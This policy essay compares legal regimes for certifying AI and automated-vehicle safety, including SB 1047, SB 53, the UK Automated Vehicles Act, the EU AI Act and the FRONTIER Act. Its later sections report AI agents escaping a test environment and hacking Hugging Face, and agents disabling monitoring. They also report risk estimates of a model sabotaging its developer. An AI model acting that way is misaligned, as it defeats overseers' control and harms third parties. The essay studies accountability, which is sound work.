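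The defense would be awkward for the head of an AI company to use. A chief executive cannot personally inspect a neural network, just as Park could not personally inspect 16 warehouses. If nobody could have detected a particular fault, the executive might argue that preventing it was impossible. But a prosecutor could answer that the executive could have prevented it by not releasing the model. If that argument succeeded, an executive who knew about an explanation gap and released the model anyway could not use the gap as a defense. Whether such strict personal liability would be right for AI is a separate question.

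Recent device cases mostly involve executives who knew much more than Park did. William Facteau was chief executive of Acclarent, which sold a small sinus implant. The FDA had cleared it for keeping the sinus open with saline, but prosecutors said the company had designed and marketed it to deliver a steroid. In 2016 a jury acquitted Facteau and the head of sales of fraud, but convicted each of ten misdemeanors that required no intent to mislead. Facteau was fined $1 million, and a federal appeals court upheld the convictions in 2023. In another case, Magellan Diagnostics agreed in 2024 to plead guilty and pay $42 million over blood tests for lead that sometimes gave falsely low results. Prosecutors had also charged three former executives, including the chief executive, with concealing the fault.

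### What California makes a manufacturer certify

California comes closer than the FDA to asking for a claim about outcomes. Manufacturers must apply to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before deploying automated vehicles there. The DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify in its application that it has tested the vehicles and "is satisfied, based on the results of the tests and validations", that they are safe for the state's public roads.

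Unlike the signer of an FDA form, the company has to reach a conclusion about the vehicles. But it certifies that it is satisfied and on what basis, so a later crash would not by itself make the certificate false. The certificate would be false if the company had not run the tests, or if its own engineers had concluded that the vehicles were not ready.

The other certificates are mostly about design. The manufacturer must describe the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions the vehicles are built for, and certify that the vehicles are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside it. It also certifies that the system is designed to obey traffic law, except where breaking a rule would make people safer, and that the vehicles meet current industry standards for defending against cyberattacks. It also promises to update the software when needed to improve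 safety.

The DMV also asks for evidence. Most manufacturers must have driven at least 50,000 test miles in autonomous mode on public roads, and makers of heavy trucks must have driven 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one. Applicants describe their safety case, an organized argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The department can consult outside experts about the safety case, and approves an application only after testing has satisfied the department that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk.

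A manufacturer needs new approval before it operates its vehicles in new areas or on new types of road, or raises their top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. If it has given the DMV misleading information, the DMV can suspend its permit after 30 days' notice, or immediately if the misrepresentation relates to the safety of the driving system.

These rules leave out the chief executive. The manufacturer makes the certifications, and whoever completes each plan or report must sign it under penalty of perjury. The signer could be an engineer several levels below the person who decided to launch.

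### False safety information under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* addresses that problem by letting the government require each company to name someone who will answer for its information. A minister authorizes a vehicle that can drive itself "safely" and "legally". "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, which the minister must set with the aim that these vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The company behind the vehicle is generally responsible for making sure it continues to meet both requirements. The company can lose the authorization because of crashes, but the serious criminal offenses are about what it told the government.

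| Section | Who can be guilty | What happened | Defense | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | The company | It gave false or misleading safety information, or failed to supply information it had to give | It took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence | 5 years |
| 25 | Anyone who committed a section 24 offense | Someone died or suffered serious injury in the kind of incident that accurate information would have warned about | The earlier offense no longer had a significant effect on the risk | 14 years |
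| 26 | The nominated individual | The company committed an offense involving information for which this person was responsible | This person took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence | 5 years |
| 27 | A senior manager | The manager consented to the company's offense or connived in it | None specified | 5 years |

Under section 24, prosecutors don't have to prove that the company knew its information was false. Information counts as relevant to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. Anyone who deliberately destroys or alters such information also commits an offense and cannot use the due diligence defense.

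Suppose a programming error removes 40 near misses with cyclists from the data a company sends to the minister. Someone who signed the FDA's form believing the data were complete would have told the truth. Under the UK act, the nominated individual would have to prove that they took reasonable precautions, such as having a second person compare the totals with the vehicles' own logs. The aggravated offense in section 25 could apply if one of the cars later killed a cyclist in the same sort of incident, but not if the car skidded on ice and hit a wall.

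Unusually, section 26 requires a court deciding whether the nominated individual is guilty to ignore the company's due diligence defense, so a careless individual can be convicted even though the company is not. The individual must have agreed to the nomination, and before accepting, sensible candidates would presumably want the authority to stop a filing. Section 27 covers managers with a significant role in running the company or the relevant activities, but only if they went along with the offense. A chief executive who is not the nominated individual and never asked about the data would probably not be liable under it.

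Sections 24 to 27 take effect only when ministers bring them into force, and the government says it aims to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. Ministers also cannot authorize any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The UK therefore has no record yet of how these offenses work in practice.

### What Waymo's record can support

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has better evidence for a claim about outcomes than almost any other AI company. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

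An executive could sign a statement based on that figure without knowing why the network brakes when it does. This is possible because miles are a natural unit for measuring exposure, injury crashes are hard to hide, and human drivers provide a standard of comparison that the public already tolerates. The claim is also about a rate, so one more crash would not disprove it. The executive would have to add that Waymo did the analysis itself, that it covers only the places where the cars drove, and that the software changed during the period studied.

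The record is less informative about rarer events such as deaths. US drivers average roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers might have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo covered, too few for a confident comparison. Despite Waymo's good averages, several of its cars drove into a construction closure on California's freeways in the fall of 2026, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo said nobody had been hurt. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls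 On The Same Day* (2026).

The 82% figure was consistent with all of this, because it covered injury crashes across all the miles, while the freeway failures occurred in particular situations. An executive's earlier attestation that Waymo's cars caused fewer injuries than human drivers would still have been true in November, but an attestation that they would stop for the police would not.

A frontier developer has a harder task with the dangers that worry governments most. It can count conversations, but it can't easily tell which ones helped someone plan an attack, and the harm may come years later. Because a single successful attack could be a catastrophe, the company would also need to show that the failure rate is very low, which takes an enormous number of trials.

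### The EU declaration of conformity

The European Union already requires a signed statement about the product for some AI systems. Under its AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, must draw up an EU declaration of conformity. The declaration identifies the system, states that the system conforms to the act, and states that the provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility. The person who signs it gives their name and job title, and the provider must keep it available to the authorities for ten years.

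Under the act, a claim that one of these systems conforms is mostly a claim about what the provider has done. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The claim also covers the product itself, which must be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. For most of the listed uses, the provider checks all of this itself, without an outside body. If it breaches its main duties, it faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The act imposes no personal penalty on the person who signs.

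An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses the act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Models with no fixed intended use

All of these regimes depend on the maker saying what the product is for. The FDA compares a device with others that have the same intended use, California asks for an operational design domain for automated vehicles, and the EU judges a high-risk system by its intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no specific intended use. People use the same model to write contracts, plan holidays, fix software and ask about a rash, and its developer could not list all the uses, let alone test them. An executive who certified that such a model was safe for its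 intended use would be telling people almost nothing.

The FDA is already dealing with a version of this problem in medical devices that use generative AI. In a discussion paper issued on August 18, 2026, the agency noted that these devices may bring risks that older software and AI devices do not, and proposed sorting them by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports that approach in principle and points out that the devices range from information tools for patients to systems that can initiate clinical orders. The Chamber wants the FDA to leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a medical device.

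PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether some of these devices should have to demonstrate competence in their intended clinical tasks. People accept similar tests for doctors, whose examinations cover a small sample of what they will later face. But examiners know from long experience how a doctor who passes is likely to perform on everything else. Nobody has that experience with a new model, which may answer a hard question well and then fail an easy one.

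Defenders of product responsibility can argue that the company that gives a model a purpose before it reaches a patient should vouch for the product. A company that builds a device for reading X-rays on top of a general model has chosen a use, can test the device for that use and can report the results to the FDA. Because that company may know little about the underlying model, the FDA has proposed master files, through which the model's developer could voluntarily give the agency information that the agency would keep confidential. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA what is in the capsule without revealing the recipe to the drug company that uses it.

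The developer cannot always leave this to its customers. The Acclarent case shows that a company's conduct can reveal an intended use that its paperwork leaves out. A developer that advertised its chatbot for diagnosis would struggle to argue that it never intended that use. EU law also requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so they cannot consider only the uses their instructions describe.

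This answer works well for medical advice and much less well for weapons. No company sells a model for making weapons, so no downstream customer has chosen that use and could vouch for it. The developer would have to vouch that the model will not help make weapons, much as California requires a manufacturer to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the conditions they were designed for. A car can usually detect whether it is on a mapped road, but a model has to infer a stranger's purpose from the words of a request, which may be the same for a chemistry student and a poisoner.

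The developer's chief executive could still borrow California's wording and certify that, based on the company's tests, they are satisfied that the model's safeguards against this misuse are good enough to release it. California's DMV can examine the evidence behind a manufacturer's certification before the cars go into service. Without a similar right to see the developer's tests, the public would learn only that its chief executive was satisfied.

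## The case for publishing the evidence, as frontier AI laws and company frameworks do

If the public learns only that a chief executive is satisfied, one remedy is to publish the evidence that satisfied them. Supporters of this approach point out that the science is young, and that researchers still disagree about which tests reveal dangerous abilities and which safeguards hold up against a determined user. A legislature that prescribes tests now may choose the wrong ones, and an executive who signs a conclusion about safety claims knowledge that nobody has. But the company knows what it planned, which tests it ran and what they showed. The law can require it to publish all of this and punish it for lying, and an executive can truthfully attest that the published account is accurate.

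The AI developer Anthropic argued for this from experience in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a July letter to a California legislator. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety framework, which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, but they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The letter proposed that the state require every large developer to publish such a plan but let the company choose its contents. Unless a catastrophe was imminent, the state would punish only a company that failed to publish or carry out its plan, or lied about it. If a catastrophe happened and a plan that fell short of best practice had materially contributed to it, the company would share the liability. Anthropic stood to gain from looser rules, but a company with nothing to hide could make the same argument.

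### How SB 1047 lost its perjury clause

SB 1047, the bill that Anthropic wanted to change, originally required much more. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarizes the March version. Under that version, a developer had to decide before training a very large model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping to create a weapon that causes mass casualties, even after later modifications. The developer had to certify the determination under penalty of perjury and explain its basis.

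A developer that could not make the determination had to adopt safeguards, including a way to shut the model down. Until it could make the determination, it also had to certify its compliance every year, and its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the certification.

The determination was an unusually difficult outcome claim because the model did not exist yet. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, the startup founder Chris Lengerich calls such a judgment impossible. But the bill allowed a developer to decline to make the determination and accept the safeguards instead. A developer that made an honest mistake could stay in compliance by reporting it promptly and taking the model out of operation.

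By the summer, officers also had to sign the certificate under penalty of perjury. It had to describe how serious the model's harms might be and assess the risk that the developer's safety plan would not prevent them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in nearly 100 AI companies, attacked this clause in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), an August letter to Wiener. The firm argued that officers would have to guess which risks to include and how to describe them, and might face prosecution for leaving out a dire but unlikely consequence. Their lawyers would therefore tell them to list every risk they could think of, the firm said, which would make the certificates less informative.

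Y Combinator, a startup accelerator that also opposed the bill, went further and promoted the idea that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* answers that perjury in California requires a person to state something as true while knowing it is false. An officer could not commit perjury by omitting a danger they had never thought of. This also answers much of the investors' fear of prosecution. Their point about padding is stronger, and it applies to civil penalties too, because a company can list another risk at almost no cost but could be fined heavily for omitting one.

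Anthropic had asked for the same change ten days before the investors' letter. One of its minor requests was to remove criminal penalties and terms like "perjury", which it considered unnecessary to the bill's main aims. On August 15, Wiener dropped the perjury penalty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), he said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. He maintained that opponents had misrepresented the clause, and that civil penalties were enough to deter lying to the government. But The Nation (2024) reported that month that he had been reluctant to give up all enforcement before harm occurs.

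The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), kept the requirement for an officer's signature. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance, with the first due within 30 days of release. The statement had to assess the possible harms and the risk that the safety plan would fall short. It also had to explain how the signer had verified compliance, list the materials the signer had reviewed, describe the supporting tests, and give contact details for any outsiders the company relied on to validate its compliance.

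That last requirement would have improved the form in the earlier example, where the chief executive mentions only having read a summary. A regulator reading an SB 1047 statement could have seen whether the signer had read the test results or only a summary, and could have called the outside evaluator. The signer would not have had to explain the model or promise that it was harmless. But the bill reserved its largest civil penalties for violations that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. For a false statement that did neither, the attorney general could have sought a court order or damages, but not those penalties.

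Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so no officer ever signed the statement.

### What SB 53 makes developers publish

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, to carry them out. It became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenues above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

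California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these companies to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model might evade the people overseeing it.

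A company must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The company can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

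The state gets some information that the public does not. Companies send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The rule against lying covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The rule extends beyond the formal reports, so it could apply to a press release or a chief executive's interview. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

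The exception protects a company only if it acted both reasonably and in good faith. Suppose a model refused 907 of 1,000 dangerous requests, but an employee typed 970 into the report by mistake. The company acted in good faith, but to decide whether publishing the number was reasonable, a court might ask whether anyone had compared the report with the test records. Like the due diligence defense in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, the exception gives a company a reason to check its figures.

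SB 53 does not require executives to sign anything, and the chief executive of a large developer can leave the whole report to others without breaking this law. The company publishes the documents and pays any penalty, up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can bring a case.

### Whistleblowers as a check on published evidence

Transparency reports give summaries, so readers usually cannot tell whether the company left out an embarrassing test, but the evaluators who ran it can. SB 53 therefore protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not prevent them from reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, or colleagues with the power to investigate, or retaliate against them for doing so, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and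 substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except for anyone accused in the report. Even if chief executives sign nothing, receiving these reports will make it harder for them to claim later that nobody mentioned the problem.

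The protections are narrower than Wiener first proposed because later amendments removed contractors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A member of an outside red team may know exactly what a report omits but would not have these protections. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

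### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and then amended it to follow California's law more closely. It sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and leaves whistleblower protection to the state's general labor law. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also requires companies to bring in outside auditors.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, and companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they meet those duties. Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories write a framework, much as California requires, and a Model Report on each model. They send the full documents to the EU's AI Office but publish only summarized versions, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

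| | California's SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Framework and a report on each new model, both public | Much the same | Framework and Model Reports for the AI Office, with some public summaries |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours to an authority if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
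| False statements | A ban, except for reasonable statements in good faith | A similar ban and exception | Fines under the AI Act for misleading answers to official requests |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Code issued July 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
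| Executive's signature on the reports | None | None | None |

The EU code requires companies to explain more of their reasoning than SB 53 does. In a Model Report, a company must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. In the earlier example of the engineer who relaxed a filter, anyone who had read a report naming the filter as a condition would have known that the report's conclusion no longer held. Companies that sign the code also promise not to retaliate against workers who take concerns to the AI Office, and to remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year.

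The code calls for companies to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level, from the board down. An executive can therefore be responsible for a model's risks under the company's own framework without attesting to the report on those risks.

### Who decides on a release

Company frameworks are more specific than the laws about who decides whether to release a model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee oversees this process.

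Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the central role to its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, act as a further check. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers the decision to internal governance bodies instead of a named executive. These bodies are meant to review a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level, the framework's term for an ability that could cause severe harm without safeguards.

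These frameworks describe thresholds, tests and safeguards without promising that a model will be harmless, and they leave somebody to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive already takes part in that judgment and has to read or hear enough to make it. Asking the same person to sign a statement that the published evidence matches what they saw would add little work. It would also stop a company from giving its chief executive one account and the public another.

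### What "cannot rule out" and "very low" claim

Most readers will skip to the conclusion of a risk report, where the company sums up hundreds of pages in a sentence or two. These conclusions are carefully worded, and it can be hard to tell how much the company is claiming.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. That statement describes the company's evidence rather than the model, so an executive could sign it without understanding how the model works. It also puts the burden on the company to show that the danger is absent before relaxing the safeguards. But it gives no probability, and it would be equally true if the evaluators thought there was a 2% or a 70% chance that the model had crossed the threshold.

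The phrase was useful in this case because Anthropic's framework required the company to respond to it by protecting against misuse, even without proof that the model was dangerous. If a developer wrote "we cannot rule out serious misuse" and then released the model with no further safeguards, the phrase would only be a disclaimer.

Anthropic made a bolder claim about Claude Opus 4.6 in its February 2026 report on sabotage. It judged that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk of the model acting on its own, against the company's intentions, in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. This goes beyond describing the tests, because "very low" is an estimate of what the model will do. One reader may take it to mean one chance in a hundred, while another may take it to mean one in a million. "Not negligible" means that the model should not be treated as safe, but it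 does not narrow the range much.

Events could hardly prove this sentence false, because a risk that is very low but not negligible is consistent with both a disaster and no disaster. An investigator could still check whether the company's experts believed the sentence when it was published, and whether the report gave the reasons that persuaded them. It would be easier to hold the company to a range of probabilities, although a precise figure might suggest more knowledge than anyone had.

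### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, the wording of a conclusion led to the first prominent dispute under SB 53. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its CEO, Sam Altman, described as the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law. The framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

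OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

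The dispute was therefore partly about whether the model had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

"Did not demonstrate" describes the test results, and a model can have an ability that it did not show in the tests. "Proxy evaluations" are tests of something easier to measure that the company believes goes along with autonomy. OpenAI used them because, as it acknowledged, it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Both phrases are suitably modest. "Our experts agreed" would have been more accurate than "confirmed", which is too strong because the experts worked for OpenAI and had no definitive test either.

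The company concluded from this modest finding that the special safeguards did not apply. Under its reading of the framework, not having seen autonomy had the same effect as knowing there was none. Anthropic, by contrast, had added protection because it was uncertain about Claude Opus 4. Readers of either company's report, and the executives who sign it, need to know whether the framework requires safeguards when the company is uncertain.

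In this case, publication worked much as its supporters hope. A small outside group compared OpenAI's framework with the company's account of a release, found an apparent conflict and got a public answer within days. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the complaint did not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

### Accurate reports that still mislead

The case is harder when outsiders can't see what is missing. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents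 in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, including by publishing detailed technical and independent reports. OpenAI also said the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The court has not yet decided who is right. If the state's figures are correct, all 27 disclosures could be accurate and still give the public the wrong idea of how often this happened. An executive attesting to published evidence should therefore also say whether it is complete and how the company decided what to count.

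The lawsuit may also persuade other developers that it is safer to publish less. Boone reports that the attorney general supported the case with OpenAI's own publications, including its disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. A reader of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* similarly objected that the ban on misleading statements would lead companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring large developers to publish formal reports, but it cannot make their researchers volunteer anything more.

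### Being truthful about a weak plan

A company can also publish a poor plan, follow it exactly and describe it honestly. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor, because a developer can adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and change it as needed. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the law sets no particular standards for what the disclosures must contain. A company that rarely uses outside assessors could say so in its framework, and the disclosure would be truthful.

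The enforcement rules may encourage companies to write weak plans, since a company that promises twenty tests has more ways to break the law than one that promises five. A company that finds a promise inconvenient can change its framework and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026 no longer committed it to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. The company published its reasons, and critics could object to them, but a transparency law could not have made it keep the old promise.

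Supporters can reply that a public plan is easier to improve than a secret one. Legislators can compare frameworks and require the best practices, and business customers can ask why one developer tests for a danger that another ignores. If legislators wrote bad rules first, those would be harder to undo, because companies would build their testing around them. This is a good argument for starting with publication, but it becomes less persuasive each year that nobody acts on what the companies publish.

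Anthropic's 2024 proposal was stronger because it would have made a company liable if a weakness in its plan contributed to a catastrophe. The final text of SB 1047 adopted a version of this by making the quality of a developer's plan, and how it compared with similar developers' plans, relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. SB 53 has no such provision. It punishes dishonesty, as the proposal also recommended, but leaves the consequences of an honest but inadequate plan to other laws.

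SB 1047's signed statement would also have helped, because it would have required the officer to assess the risk that following the plan would not be enough. An officer with a weak plan would have had to admit the weakness in writing or sign an assessment that the company's own evaluators could contradict.

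## The case for having outsiders sign instead

The officer who signed SB 1047's statement would have worked for the company that wanted to release the model. People who want outsiders to sign think this makes any executive the wrong person to do it. A chief executive's pay and reputation often depend on the release, and few chief executives have the training to judge whether a model is safe. A home buyer hires a surveyor because the seller wants to sell and may know little about foundations. By the same reasoning, whoever signs for a model should be competent to examine it and have nothing to gain from its release.

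The company's own safety staff are competent but not independent. Brundage and colleagues warn that staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date, and that close-knit teams tend to suppress their doubts. An auditor who works with several developers can also notice when one lacks a safeguard the others have. Outsiders can also examine material that a company has good reason not to publish, such as the details of how it tests models for biological weapons risks. There is some evidence that outside testing helps. Government testers in the UK and the US have found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed.

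### Who signs under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would put much of this view into US law. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill went to two House committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. AI bills have generally moved slowly. As of September, none of the 11 that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

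Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties grow with its size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report on it and report serious incidents. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer must also retain an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department.

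| Document | Who signs | What the signer states |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly compliance audit | The lead auditor | The results, chiefly whether the developer substantially followed its own framework |
| Verifier's assessment, at least every six months | The verifier's lead partner | The report is accurate and omits nothing material; the verifier was qualified, had no conflicts of interest and followed the rules |
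| Verifier's opinion on the developer's response | The verifier's lead partner | Whether the developer's corrective actions are adequate |
| Transparency report on a new model | No signature required | |
| Developer's report to the government after an assessment | No signature required | |

The auditor checks whether the company followed its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. Under the bill, the verifier has to judge whether the plan is good enough, based on whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. California's SB 53 doesn't require anyone to judge whether the plan is good enough.

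The partner certifies something more limited than that judgment. The certificate combines an evidence claim, that the report is accurate and complete, with process claims about the verifier. Unlike the FDA's forms, it has no knowledge qualifier, although the bill prohibits only knowing misrepresentations and omissions by the verifier. The separate opinion on the developer's response comes closest to an outcome claim, but the partner gives it as a professional judgment.

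A verifier also has to correct outdated reports. If a change to the model or new information leads it to decide that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to tell the company and the government. In the earlier example of the engineer who relaxed a filter, a verifier that learned of the change and concluded that it mattered would have had to withdraw its finding.

But the bill lets a developer release a model without waiting for the verifier. The company in the earlier example could launch on Wednesday even if its latest assessment was five months old and covered a different model. The government can order an extra assessment. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. These powers help mainly after somebody has noticed a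 problem.

### What remains for the developer's executives

None of the bill's nine sections requires the developer's executives to sign anything. The company may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression in a transparency report, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception adds little, since a company can hardly make a statement in good faith if it knows the statement is inaccurate. Because of the word "knowingly", the mistyped refusal count in the earlier example would not have broken this rule, even if nobody had checked the figure. SB 53 is stricter about such mistakes, but the bill could displace it. The Office of Rep. Trahan lists SB 53 and the Illinois law requiring outside audits among the targets of the bill's limits on state regulation.

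The bill is stricter about the report that a very large developer sends the government after each assessment. A material misrepresentation or omission in that report can cost the company up to $1 million a day, and the bill does not explicitly require it to be deliberate. Someone at the company therefore has a strong reason to check the report, though the bill does not specify who should.

An executive could go to prison under the bill only for willfully violating an emergency order or directing someone else to violate one. Anyone who does either faces up to ten years. The bill does not require an executive to sign the reports, but the official in charge of the program might be able to add that requirement by regulation, because the bill lets that official set formats and procedures for the reports.

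### What auditors need to see

The value of an outsider's signature depends on what the company let the outsider examine. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much that was. They recommend level one as a baseline for frontier AI, although auditors at that level can speak mainly about a particular system. For example, the auditors might test the version the company supplied and take its word that customers get the same one.

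Level two is their near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more confidential information and consider risks across the whole company. At the two highest levels, auditors would also look for errors too subtle for an ordinary review to find.

Auditors' access should match the level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues list the model's internal workings, its training process, governance records, staff interviews and records of how the company allocates its computing power, which could reveal a training run that nobody had mentioned. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive files on the company's premises, or an AI system could summarize files that no outsider may see, though the auditors would then also have to trust that system.

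The FRONTIER Act would give auditors and verifiers a legal right to the unredacted records, systems and staff they reasonably need. A verifier would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report, so that readers can judge how far to trust the signature. But the bill does not protect employees who tell a verifier what the company left out, so an evaluator at the company may have to answer a verifier's questions while worrying about losing their job.

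### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have given outsiders unusual access without waiting for Congress. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, on October 15, 2026, that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

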